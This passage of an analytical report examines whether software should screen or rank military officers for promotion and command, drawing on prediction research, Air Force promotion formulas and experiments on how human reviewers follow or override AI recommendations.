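Newton and Masaitis also left out special tactics officers, who serve on the ground and follow a different career path, because including them made the predictions worse. As with the intelligence officers, the software worked less well for a group whose records looked different. Here the researchers found the problem before anyone used the results.

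Software can also advise a board without removing any files. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Increase Prediction and Reduce Subgroup Differences*, Campion, Campion and colleagues studied 1,828 applicants to the Air Force's Officer Training School, where a board of three senior officers rates each application. They used software to score what applicants wrote about their jobs, achievements and goals. These scores, combined with test results and numerical data such as college grades, had a correlation of 0.60 with the board's scores, about as close as the match between one board member's scores and another's.

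More importantly, the text scores helped to predict how people did in training even after the researchers accounted for the boards' own scores. The text scores apparently captured something useful that the boards had missed or underweighted. This is a good reason to give boards the scores as additional evidence, but a weaker reason to use them for screening, because a board can't add its own information about someone whose file it never opens. The scores also predicted success in initial training, which is very different from success as a commander.

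### Auditing the software and setting limits on it

People who object to screening often point to hidden bias. *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense*, a RAND study by Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues (2023), accepts that software can be biased but holds that decisions made by people alone are no better in this respect. An organisation can audit an algorithm and force it to meet a standard of fairness, but it can't easily do either with a board.

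To test software for bias against a particular school or job, Air Force analysts could run the kind of swap test that researchers used on summaries, changing one entry in each of the 1,041 files and scoring them all again overnight. This test is harder to run on board members, because they would remember the files and might score them differently the second time for no reason. The Air Force also destroys its boards' score sheets, so nobody can check them for patterns later.

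Analysts can then change the software, for example by stopping it from using an item or by setting a separate cut line for each branch. A board president can tell members to give instructors fair credit, but cannot check how much weight each member gives to instructing.

An Air Force case from July 2026 that involved no AI shows this advantage. According to Air Force Reserve Command's *Tech. Sgt. promotion cycle correction*, staff had marked a test for security forces with an outdated answer key, and one of them noticed after the results came out. The team rescored all 2,285 candidates, withdrew 135 promotions and gave them to 135 other people. It could do this because the scoring was mechanical and the right answers were known. An audit of AutoCSL could repeat the scoring just as easily, but it could not check the scores against known right answers, because none exist for an officer's potential.

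Someone must also decide what counts as fair. Cabreros and colleagues identify three aims in the Defense Department's policies: no discrimination, promotion on merit, and a force that represents the country. These aims can conflict. Suppose there are two groups of 100 officers, and a sound full review would select 50 from the first and 30 from the second. Selecting 40 from each would equalize the rates, but it would leave out ten officers the review would have selected from the first group and take ten it would have rejected from the second. Following the review would avoid this but leave the rates at 50% and 30%. RAND's tool lets analysts see how much accuracy they lose by enforcing one aim or another. It can't determine which aim should take priority, and the study found the department's policies too vague to settle the choice.

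Small samples also limit what an audit can detect. Newton and Masaitis found no significant effect of race or sex on their predicted scores, but only 13 of their 332 officers were women, so they could easily have missed a moderate bias against women. They found that Air Force Academy graduates got slightly higher predicted scores than officers from university training programmes, and noted that an officer's route into the service isn't necessarily related to performance. A human panel could have had the same preference for years without anyone measuring it.

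I find the argument convincing as a case for keeping records and testing them.

AutoCSL's team kept branch data to check for bias, but people still had to add most of one branch's missing officers by hand. Once people knew about the problem, they could trace it to the wording of evaluations and retrain the software, which no one could do with a board.

### From command invitations to promotion boards

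In 2025 the Army cancelled the assessment programme for which it had built AutoCSL and went back to choosing commanders by board. That May, it had still been planning an October assessment for future brigade commanders, according to Army Human Resources Command's *MILPER Number* (2025). The former officer quoted in Task & Purpose calculated that senior raters write an average of 18 words about a candidate in each evaluation, or about 90 words across five evaluations.

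This weakens the argument for a first hurdle. AutoCSL's mistakes were easier to defend because the time it saved went into five days of assessment, which produced new information about each candidate. If the next stage is a board that reads the same evaluations the software has already read, the software still saves time, but the board learns little more about the remaining candidates.

The Army is nevertheless extending the idea to promotion. At a conference in October 2025, Rampy and Malejko announced a pilot for boards that promote noncommissioned officers, the sergeants who lead enlisted soldiers. The software checks whether soldiers have the required schooling and experience and scores their evaluations. Malejko said that people could override it at every step, and that it ignores names, branches and ranks to reduce bias. The Army hopes to use it for officers later, which would require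 new authority from Congress.

The case for automatic screening in the pilot is much stronger for course requirements than for evaluation scores. A soldier either has or hasn't completed a required course, and can prove it with a certificate if the database is wrong. An evaluation score is an estimate of merit, which a soldier can't disprove in the same way. Ignoring branches is also a doubtful safeguard when screening on evaluation scores, given what happened to the intelligence officers.

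The Air Force has been more cautious, at least in how it describes its plans. In May 2026 its senior enlisted leader, David Wolfe, said it was experimenting with automating parts of officer promotion boards but "not letting AI pick", according to Military Times. Wolfe said the software would work in the background to make records easier for people to judge. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF* adds that the experiments look at how the service ran past promotion boards and chose people for awards. However, Military Times lists screening and ranking among the uses, and either would influence the result far more than making records easier to judge.

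The Navy uses recommendations for a less risky purpose, matching sailors with their next jobs. In DefenseScoop's *Navy looking to expand AI-enabled pilot for talent management* (2026), Ben Kohlmann, an assistant secretary of the Navy, described software that sends each sailor a list of ten suitable jobs, which the sailor can ignore. Kohlmann said a couple of thousand people had taken part and 40% more sailors had decided to stay for a second term.

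A month later, in Military Times' *AI powered tool helps Navy talk thousands of sailors out of leaving* (2026), Rear Adm. Jeffrey Heames gave figures for Project Compass, which appears to be the same pilot. He said the Navy was sending 10,000 to 15,000 emails, and that sailors who received recommendations applied for three jobs on average, compared with two for the others. Neither official described a randomised comparison, so the sailors who got emails may have differed in other ways. More applications also don't necessarily mean better matches, and Heames said only that the Navy hoped for better matches.

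A separate Navy programme, Full Power Navy, uses data to identify sailors who may be about to leave, and their commanders try to persuade them to stay. Heames said 3,300 sailors had changed their minds since February 2025. The commanders could offer a different job or location, which probably mattered more to the sailors than the software.

Job recommendations avoid the main problem with AutoCSL because the sailor sees the output. A sailor who gets ten unsuitable suggestions knows it immediately and can apply for something else. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Recommendations for the Air Force Officer Assignment System*, Calkins, Graham and colleagues (2024) favour a similar design for Air Force officers, in which people supply information at many points and can use knowledge that the software lacks. They also doubt that most officers have enough jobs to choose from in one assignment cycle to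 need personalised recommendations.

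## The view that machines should decide some or all cases

Supporters of screening still want people to choose everyone who wins a place, but some psychologists and economists who study hiring question whether people should. They reason that a fixed rule weighs the same facts more consistently than people do. When people override a good rule, their choices tend to turn out worse than the rule's. They conclude that an organisation should drop the human decision wherever it adds more error than it corrects, which could mean letting software decide some or all cases.

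### Why a fixed rule can beat an expert

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish two ways to use facts about a person to make a prediction. In the "clinical" method, someone considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In the "mechanical" method, a formula combines them. A promotion board uses the clinical method even though it produces numbers, because no rule determines how a member turns a file into a score of 8.0.

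Paul Meehl, a psychologist, opened the debate with a 1954 book that compared human judgement with formulas and favoured the formulas. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues later pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

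The best evidence on employment comes from *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), which pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of workers and students. In each, experts and a formula predicted the same outcome. The experts knew the jobs and had all the information the formula used, and in many cases they had extra information about the candidates. For the samples of workers, the table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

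| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The last column estimates how well the formula would do on new people if its weights stayed the same. The table includes it because a formula fitted to one group of people partly fits chance patterns in that group's data.

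The formula's lead in predicting job performance is large on both estimates, but its lead in predicting advancement, the outcome closest to promotion, is small on one and zero on the other. The advancement results come from five samples covering only 683 people. The one military sample, from a 1982 study by Tziner and Dolan, consisted of 193 candidates at an assessment centre for future women officers. In that sample, the formula's correlation was 0.47 and the assessors' was 0.38, before any correction for overfitting. A cautious reader could conclude that formulas predict advancement about as well as experts do, perhaps slightly better. That would still help the case for automation, since a formula takes much less of senior officers' time.

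Formulas do well mainly because experts are inconsistent. A board member who normally values command above staff work may reverse the two for an officer whose staff job sounds glamorous. Kuncel and colleagues describe research in which a formula built from an expert's own past judgements predicted outcomes better than the expert did, because it applied the expert's priorities consistently. In principle, software trained on board scores could predict outcomes better than the boards for the same reason, although it would also apply their prejudices consistently.

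Adding more judges also reduces inconsistency. Kuncel and colleagues think that averaging several raters is the most promising way to improve expert prediction. An Air Force board already adds up five secret scores, so one member's lapse in judgment affects the result less than a lone manager's would. The formula probably outperforms a board like this by less than it outperforms one person, though some of the experts in the pooled studies also worked in groups.

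Kuncel and colleagues think people collect information well but combine it badly. They would keep experts for interviews and assessments and have a formula combine the results. They also suggest compromises, since few employers will accept that arrangement. For example, experts could start from the formula's score, make limited adjustments and write down the reason for each one.

Most of this research predates software that reads text. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, reviews nearly 20 studies published since 2016, some of which Campion co-wrote. The software's scores agreed with human ratings about as well as two people's ratings agreed with each other, a correlation of about 0.60. The scores also predicted job performance about as well as a mental ability test does, with a correlation of about 0.20 before statistical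 corrections. Campion considers this enough to justify using machine learning in selection, but wants more research on whether it predicts better than human raters. The studies are good evidence that software can replace a rater, but weaker evidence that the replacement would improve decisions.

### What happened when managers overrode a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Half the workers who left did so within about 99 days, after the firms had paid for weeks of training. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone.

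The test itself improved retention. Locations adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers then measured how often each of 445 managers made an "exception" by hiring a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. That makes two exceptions, because the yellow was hired over two greens. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the most possible, so the manager's exception rate is two out of six, or 33%. The average rate was 22%.

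Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location who had similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter. Exceptions also seemed to waste much of the test's value, since locations with an exception rate one standard deviation above average got less than half the average benefit from it.

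Hoffman and colleagues checked whether these managers had seen something in their yellows and reds that the test had missed. They compared them with applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen over them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer than the reds. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows chosen over them, a difference that could have been due to chance. Some of the firms also recorded output per hour, and the researchers found no sign that managers were choosing faster workers at the expense of longer stays.

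The study was observational, and the researchers couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would look like one who ignored the test. The result held, however, when they kept only the groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs. A more important limitation is that the study compares managers who overrode the test often with managers who did so less, so it doesn't show that a firm should ban overrides. The best policy might be to cap them, which would let managers still use their strongest information.

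The jobs were also very different from commanding a squadron. Each worker did one repetitive task alone, and the managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them afterwards. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's private knowledge may be worth more in skilled work. They cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals provided useful information that was missing from CVs and other measures. Promotion board members outrank the candidates and have usually done similar jobs, so they may resemble the scientific reviewers more than the hiring managers.

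People usually defend overrides by pointing to exceptions that nobody could foresee when writing the formula. In Meehl's own example, a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight, but that person has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. A promotion file can contain a similar exception, such as a year of poor reports after a death in the family.

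Kuncel and colleagues reply that experts think they see broken legs much more often than they do. In the research they cite, experts' additional knowledge made predictions little or no more accurate. But this is an average, which truly rare cases hardly affect. The Air Force could let board members override a formula only by naming a fact missing from the data, such as a bereavement, and not because of a general feeling about the major. It could then check whether officers promoted this way did well.

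### How the Air Force promotes by formula

Armed forces already decide many enlisted promotions by arithmetic. The US Air Force does so for promotions to staff sergeant and technical sergeant, the fifth and sixth of its nine enlisted grades. In 2026 it selected 12,671 of 39,774 candidates for staff sergeant and 6,668 of 25,080 for technical sergeant, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *Air Force releases Staff Sergeant promotion cycle statistics* and *Air Force releases Technical Sergeant promotion cycle statistics*.

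The U.S. Air Force's *Enlisted Airman Promotion and Demotion Programs* (2024) gives the formula. This example applies it to an invented candidate competing for staff sergeant for the second time.

| Factor | Maximum points | Candidate's points |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the airman's own specialty | 100 | 68.00 |
| General test | 100 | 72.50 |
| Medals | 25 | 4.00 |
| Promotion recommendations | 285 | 230.00 |
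| Total | 510 | 374.50 |

The test points are the percentage of correct answers. The candidate has a commendation medal, worth 3 points, and an achievement medal, worth 1. The latest performance report has a "Must Promote" recommendation, worth 220 points, and the one before it has a "Promote" recommendation, worth 10 because older reports count for much less.

The Air Force ranks everyone in the same specialty by total score and fills the places from the top. It takes everyone who ties at the cut line, so it needs no gray zone. The average score of those selected for staff sergeant in 2026 was 365.18, but each specialty has its own cut line, so our candidate's 374.50 might be enough in one specialty but not in another.

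Most of these points come from human judgement. The top recommendation, "Promote Now", is worth 250 points and an ordinary "Promote" is worth 200. An airman rated "Promote" would have to score 25 percentage points higher on both tests to make up the difference. The formula still relies on superiors' opinions, but it requires superiors to commit to them earlier and on a fixed scale, and it gives those opinions the same weight for everybody. This is close to the division of labour that Kuncel and colleagues recommend.

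A selected airman still can't take the new rank until the commander recommends it in writing, and the commander can delay or block the promotion. Commanders can also promote a limited number of people outside the formula, for reasons the points don't capture. An airman just below the cut line gets no such routine review. The Air Force thus has a person check each promotion but leaves rejections to the formula, while someone worried about wrongful exclusion would probably do the opposite.

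The Air Force switches to boards from master sergeant upwards. Three panel members score each file from 6 to 10, much as officer boards do. The Air Force evidently trusts a formula for junior promotions but wants people to read the files of those who will lead larger groups.

The Army mixes the two methods for promotion to sergeant and staff sergeant. A local board first interviews a soldier and decides whether to recommend promotion. Army headquarters then publishes monthly cut-off scores, and recommended soldiers with enough points move up. According to the U.S. Army's *HQDA Promotion Point Cutoff Scores (COS) for 01 February 2026* (2026), a sergeant normally needs 70 months of service, including 16 as a sergeant, before going to a board for staff sergeant. Strong candidates can go after 46 months, including six as a sergeant. The board judges whether a soldier is ready, and points determine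 the order of promotion. In the Air Force, selection depends mostly on points, and the commander's approval comes last.

#### Published formulas and learned models

These systems don't prove that an armed service could hand officer promotions to a learned model. An airman receives a notice with the score, can check every number on it and can ask for reconsideration if one is wrong. The weights are also public. The Air Force announced in advance that it would stop awarding points for seniority from the 2017 promotion cycles, as *USAF promotion news TIG and TIS points are out* reported.

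This openness helps people catch mistakes. In 2018, airmen who maintained refuelling and bomber aircraft questioned the selection rates in their specialty. Staff investigated and found they had considered 57 people in the wrong group, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *Technical sergeant promotion cycle correction*. The officers AutoCSL left out would have had much more trouble spotting a problem because they couldn't work out their own scores.

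A published formula can still go badly wrong, because it repeats the same mistake for everyone. The outdated answer key that led the Air Force to withdraw 135 promotions in 2026 had caused 27 marking errors, according to a notice on the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's website. FOX 13 Seattle's *Air Force rescinds 135 promotions after scoring error* reports that there were 586 places, so nearly a quarter had gone to the wrong people. Colleagues on a promotion board may offset a tired member's scattered errors, but nothing offset the error in the answer key until an employee noticed it.

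A learned model can repeat a mistake just as widely, and its weights come from past decisions, which may not show who performed well. Evidence that formulas work also doesn't automatically apply to learned models. Many of the formulas that Kuncel and colleagues studied combined test scores and ratings from assessment exercises, sometimes by averaging them. Searching fifteen years of reports for telling phrases is a different task. A model may do it well, but the Air Force would have to show that separately.

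Candidates can also learn to game a known rule, but this matters less when the rule rewards something the service wants. The U.S. Air Force's *Weighted Airman Promotion System (WAPS) Catalog* (2025) lists what airmen should study, and the general test draws on a single handbook, so an airman who tries to game that test ends up learning the handbook. The Air Force does worry about cheating, and forbids airmen to study for the tests in groups. Medals are easier to abuse, since a friendly superior could recommend one for the points, but the formula limits medals to 25 points.

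Phrases are much easier to fake than test scores. If a model gives credit for "Joint Staff next", a rater can easily add it to every report, and soon the phrase no longer helps the software or the board tell officers apart. Campion warns that candidates can now have a chatbot write their narratives and answer unsupervised tests. The service could slow this down by keeping the model's weights secret, but then officers could not check their own scores.

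### Settling clear cases and referring the rest

A service could let software decide the clear cases and have a board decide the rest. This would require two thresholds instead of one cut line. The software would promote candidates who score above the upper threshold, reject those who score below the lower one, and send those in between to the board.

The position of each threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Let p be the chance that a sound full review would select an officer. Each option then has an expected cost:

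- Automatic approval: (1 − p) × the cost of a wrongful selection
- Automatic rejection: p × the cost of a wrongful exclusion
- Referral: the cost of a board's time

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a review counts as a loss of 1 unit, a wrongful selection as 10 and a wrongful exclusion as 50. Let p be the probability that a candidate should be selected. Automatic approval has a lower expected loss than a review when (1 − p) × 10 is less than 1, so when p is above 90%. Automatic rejection has a lower expected loss than a review when p × 50 is less than 1, so when p is below 2%. The board should review everyone in between.

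This calculation assumes that the board never makes mistakes. If it does, referring a case risks an error as well as taking up the members' time, so software should settle more cases at both ends of the range. The dispute over whether human judgement adds error is therefore partly about where to set the thresholds.

In the major's category of 1,041 officers, software might approve 300 and reject 300. The board would read the other 441 files and fill the remaining 185 places. At twenty minutes per file, one reader would need 147 hours instead of 347. The major, whose score falls at the cut line, would still get a full review. Officer boards already do something similar when they rescore only the gray zone, but by then members have read every file once.

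The Air Force has a written rule of this kind for senior sergeants whose records contained an error. If the corrected data raise a sergeant's total to the cut-off, the sergeant is selected without another board. If even the maximum board score of 450 wouldn't be enough, the service refuses a new board. Sergeants between these limits may get one. Both automatic outcomes are safe because they follow from arithmetic, whereas software that predicts what a board would think of the major could be wrong. The automatic approval probably has little use now, because the current rules rank these sergeants on the board's score alone.

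#### Software that may approve but never reject

A stricter version removes the lower threshold, so software may approve a clear case but only a person may turn someone down. The calculation above approaches this rule as the harm assigned to a wrongful exclusion rises. At 500 units instead of 50, software could reject only officers with less than a 0.2% chance, and at a high enough value it could reject no one. Some laws on automated dismissal likewise require a person to make the decision that does the harm.

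The US Defense Department has let software decide some security clearance cases. The software can grant some lower-level clearances when a background investigation finds nothing adverse, and a human adjudicator decides the other cases. A person reviews an applicant who has an old debt or a foreign relative, while applicants with clean records don't have to wait for that review. The risk is that the software could clear someone whose record looks clean because they hid a foreign contact.

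Clearances suit this rule because there is no fixed number of them, so approving one applicant takes nothing from another. The same is true when software confirms that a soldier has completed a required course. Promotions, however, are limited in number. In the major's category, approve-only software might promote 300 officers and leave the board to read 741 files for 185 places, which would take one reader 247 hours. A person would make every rejection, as the rule requires, but the software would already have filled most of the places. If 2% of its approvals were wrong, six officers would miss promotion as a result, and the board could correct this only if it had the power to reopen the approved files.

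## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A rule that only a person may reject an officer protects the officer only if that person would notice a wrong recommendation. Supporters of screening and of recommendations both accept that software will make mistakes and expect people to correct them. Those who favour full automation doubt that people can tell a mistake from a sound recommendation that looks odd. Most of the evidence comes from hiring, where researchers can show the same applications to many reviewers and vary what the software recommends.

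### How review fails

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A board member might see "do not select" on our major's file, read an excellent final report, and assume the software found something bad earlier in the record.

Anchoring is less obvious. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to estimate closer to it. Suppose software rates the major's file at 7.5, which is too low, and the members see this before they vote. Without it, they would have given the same scores as in the earlier example, 8.0, 8.5, 8.0, 7.5 and 8.5, for a total of 40.5. If everyone above 7.5 comes down by half a point, the total is 38.5. That puts the major well below the gray zone, so the board doesn't score the file again. Two members still rated the major higher than the software did, so they may feel they exercised their own judgement.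 Adding up five scores evens out individual lapses, but not an influence that pushes everyone the same way.

Reviewers may also make less effort as the software improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a simple model of this. A reviewer can accept the software's recommendation or spend time and effort finding the right answer. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer and the effort of checking subtracts 0.1. Checking then always yields 0.9, so it is worthwhile only when the recommendation has less than a 90% chance of being right.

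Now suppose every recommendation is 85% likely to be right, and the reviewer checks them all and makes no mistakes. The employer then buys software whose recommendations are 95% likely to be right, so the reviewer stops checking. The share of wrong decisions rises from zero to 5%, even though the software is better and the reviewer behaved sensibly throughout.

The model assumes that checking always reveals the truth, which a promotion board can't count on. The problem could also be worse for a board because a member who skips a check saves twenty minutes, while the major may lose a career. Members might therefore stop checking long before the Air Force would want them to.

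Agreement is also easier to defend than an override, because a member who wrongly follows the software can blame it. The HR Director's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes a laboratory experiment in which some participants chose between an AI recommendation and their own judgement, while others acted as managers and set the first group's bonuses. The managers paid less to people who went against the AI's advice, even when this led to a better outcome, so a reviewer with such a manager has a good reason to follow bad advice.

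People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from software. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. It can look like healthy independence, which makes it hard to spot.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the model by hiring 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 applications for a software engineering job and pick out the applicants with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adults that included a mathematics test, so every decision had a right answer. Such answers are rare in research on hiring, and promotion boards don't have them.

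Recruiters worked with no AI or with one of three systems, and those with a system knew roughly how accurate it was. They received feedback on the first 12 applications as practice. The table covers the other 32 applications and includes only recruiters who passed an attention check.

| AI assistance | Accuracy of the AI alone | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
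|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Stronger | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the stronger AI spent much less time on each application than recruiters with the weaker AI, and they were no more accurate. Dell'Acqua concludes that they fell "asleep at the wheel". But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so it would be just as fair to say that the weaker AI made people work harder. The two AI groups differed in accuracy by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The weaker AI's advantage was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance only on a second measure, which took account of how confident recruiters were in each answer.

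Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the recruiters interfered too much. The stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but the recruiters lowered this to 74%. Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one, and doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the difference between the two groups. The recruiters had read slightly different descriptions, with the stronger AI performing "very well" and the weaker only "well", so the wording may have mattered as much as the accuracy.

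The results for the perfect AI support Collins. Recruiters were told in the instructions that it was right more than 99% of the time, and they could see this for themselves in eight practice applications. They still overrode it in about 15% of cases, and every override was a mistake. The perfect AI raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points for recruiters with little experience and by about 11 for experienced ones. Experience seems to have made recruiters more willing to trust their own judgment, which helped with the weaker AI and hurt with the perfect one. Promotion board members are very experienced, so they might well show the same pattern.

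### Biased recommendations

A biased system is harder to catch than an inaccurate one, because each of its recommendations may look reasonable by itself. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the University of Washington with 528 people recruited online, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose that person.

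Participants did the first round without AI. In later rounds they saw simulated recommendations with different amounts of racial bias. The table gives the results for high-status jobs such as construction manager and systems analyst.

| Simulated AI | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants choosing more white than non-white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | – | 49% |
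| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices followed its recommendations almost exactly. Distrusting the AI gave little protection, since participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45% less likely to favour white candidates when it strongly favoured the other candidates.

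The task in this experiment made the AI easy to follow. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting its advice. Accepting two white candidates also guaranteed a white majority among the three. And a participant who saw two white candidates recommended out of four couldn't know that the system was biased, since a fair system would sometimes make the same recommendation. The experiment therefore shows how easily reviewers let a system's preference through, but not how often they would miss a clear mistake about one person.

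Professionals with money at stake behaved differently. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Most of the team worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the summer of 2023, each participant made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had done an arithmetic task or played a game that tested whether they would repay money. Participants earned more if they chose well.

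About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third had a "fair" system that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants followed both systems to the same limited extent. Even when the AI graded the first applicant two steps above the second, they chose the first only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's recommendations.

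The researchers call this algorithm aversion and say they found no automation bias. Even this weak influence changed how groups fared. Participants without AI slightly favoured women, those using the fair system showed no preference for either sex, and those using the generic system favoured men. The generic system also led people to discriminate against Italians, although the researchers had warned them that it took account of sex and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. In its own account of the study, the Commission concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

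A reviewer can thus reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias. Suppose a system marks down instructors in every air operations file, and board members ignore the markdown four times out of five. The instructors would still get lower scores in a fifth of the cases. Near a cut line where half a point matters, that could put many of them below it.

Dismissal and discipline have attracted much less research. Bartosiak and Modlinski (2022), in *Fired by an algorithm?*, gave five cases of workplace misconduct to 76 final-year students of human resource management. The possible penalties ranged from none to dismissal. For 45 students, a fictitious AI suggested a penalty stricter than a panel of human resources experts had thought right. These students chose harsher penalties than the other 31 and took less time, averaging 104 seconds compared with 133.

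The students were testing software in an exercise, so nobody would really lose a job. They may also have found it easier to agree, because students who rejected the AI's suggestion had to choose another penalty. Real personnel software often has a similar design, with one button to approve and a form for anything else.

None of these experiments studied a military promotion board. Board members know the work, but they also read hundreds of files in a row, while most participants in the experiments saw a few dozen at most. The AI was either simulated or a simple prediction model far less capable than today's best systems. The results are still relevant because they concern how people respond to advice. Better software would make fewer mistakes, but if Dell'Acqua's model is right, people would also look for them less.

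### When people and AI do better together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered many fields, including medicine, and each measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision.

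The researchers measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large improvement, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When the task was to choose among fixed options, as a promotion board does, that shortfall was 0.27.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54 compared with using the AI alone. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern:

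| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, and participants saw its output in the same way. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who are little better than chance at spotting fake reviews have no sound basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

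Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, reports that earlier research on decision aids found the same pattern, in which a person with an aid usually does no better than the better of the two alone. People who know little about the task can do worse with an aid than the aid would alone, and experts gain little from it.

It is hard to say whether promotion boards judge officers better than the software does. In the studies that Kuncel and colleagues pooled, formulas predicted advancement little or no better than experts did. If boards are the better judges, their review of the software's decisions should produce better results than either the board or the software alone. If they aren't, their review will probably make the software's decisions worse. To find out, the Air Force would need to compare the judgments of both with officers' later performance.

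People and AI together can be more accurate than either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind, because the two made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. The gain depends on keeping the judgements separate until somebody combines them, which is different from having a doctor approve an AI's diagnosis. An Air Force board treats its members' scores the same way, keeping them separate until they are combined.

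*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), the largest recent study, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months at Jobindex, a recruitment agency and Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look at the list or skip it, and then search the database themselves. They didn't see candidates' names, photographs or sex.

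Kaya and Bogers divided the chance that a recruiter would contact a woman in the database by the chance for a man, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. If recruiters had contacted the candidates at the top of the AI's list, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the list and 0.85 for those who looked at it first and then searched.

The last figure combines two groups of candidates. Among those recruiters picked from the AI's list, the ratio was 0.79, so recruiters had corrected some of the list's imbalance but not all. Among those they found afterwards in their own searches, it was 0.88. Seeing the AI's recommendations first does not seem to have harmed recruiters' searches for people it had missed, and may have helped. A board that reads only the files that pass a screen cannot search for people the screen left out.

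The recruiters chose when to use the AI, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. Kaya and Bogers give the gain from combining people and AI as 0.063, but their averages of 0.813 and 0.854 differ by only 0.041. More importantly, they measured balance between the sexes and had no data on who was hired or how well they performed. Still, the study is evidence from recruiters' ordinary work that reviewers can reduce a system's bias, which the participants in Washington did not do.

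### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require human oversight and argues that such policies can do harm. Some of the 41 forbid decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials must be free to override the software, and some require the human contribution to be meaningful.

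Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies require of them, for the reasons the experiments illustrate, and that the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt. A service that would hesitate to let unproven software end officers' careers may feel comfortable once a colonel has to approve each result. If the software then wrongly rejects our major, the service can blame the colonel for missing a mistake that few people would have caught, while the people who chose, built and tested the software avoid responsibility.

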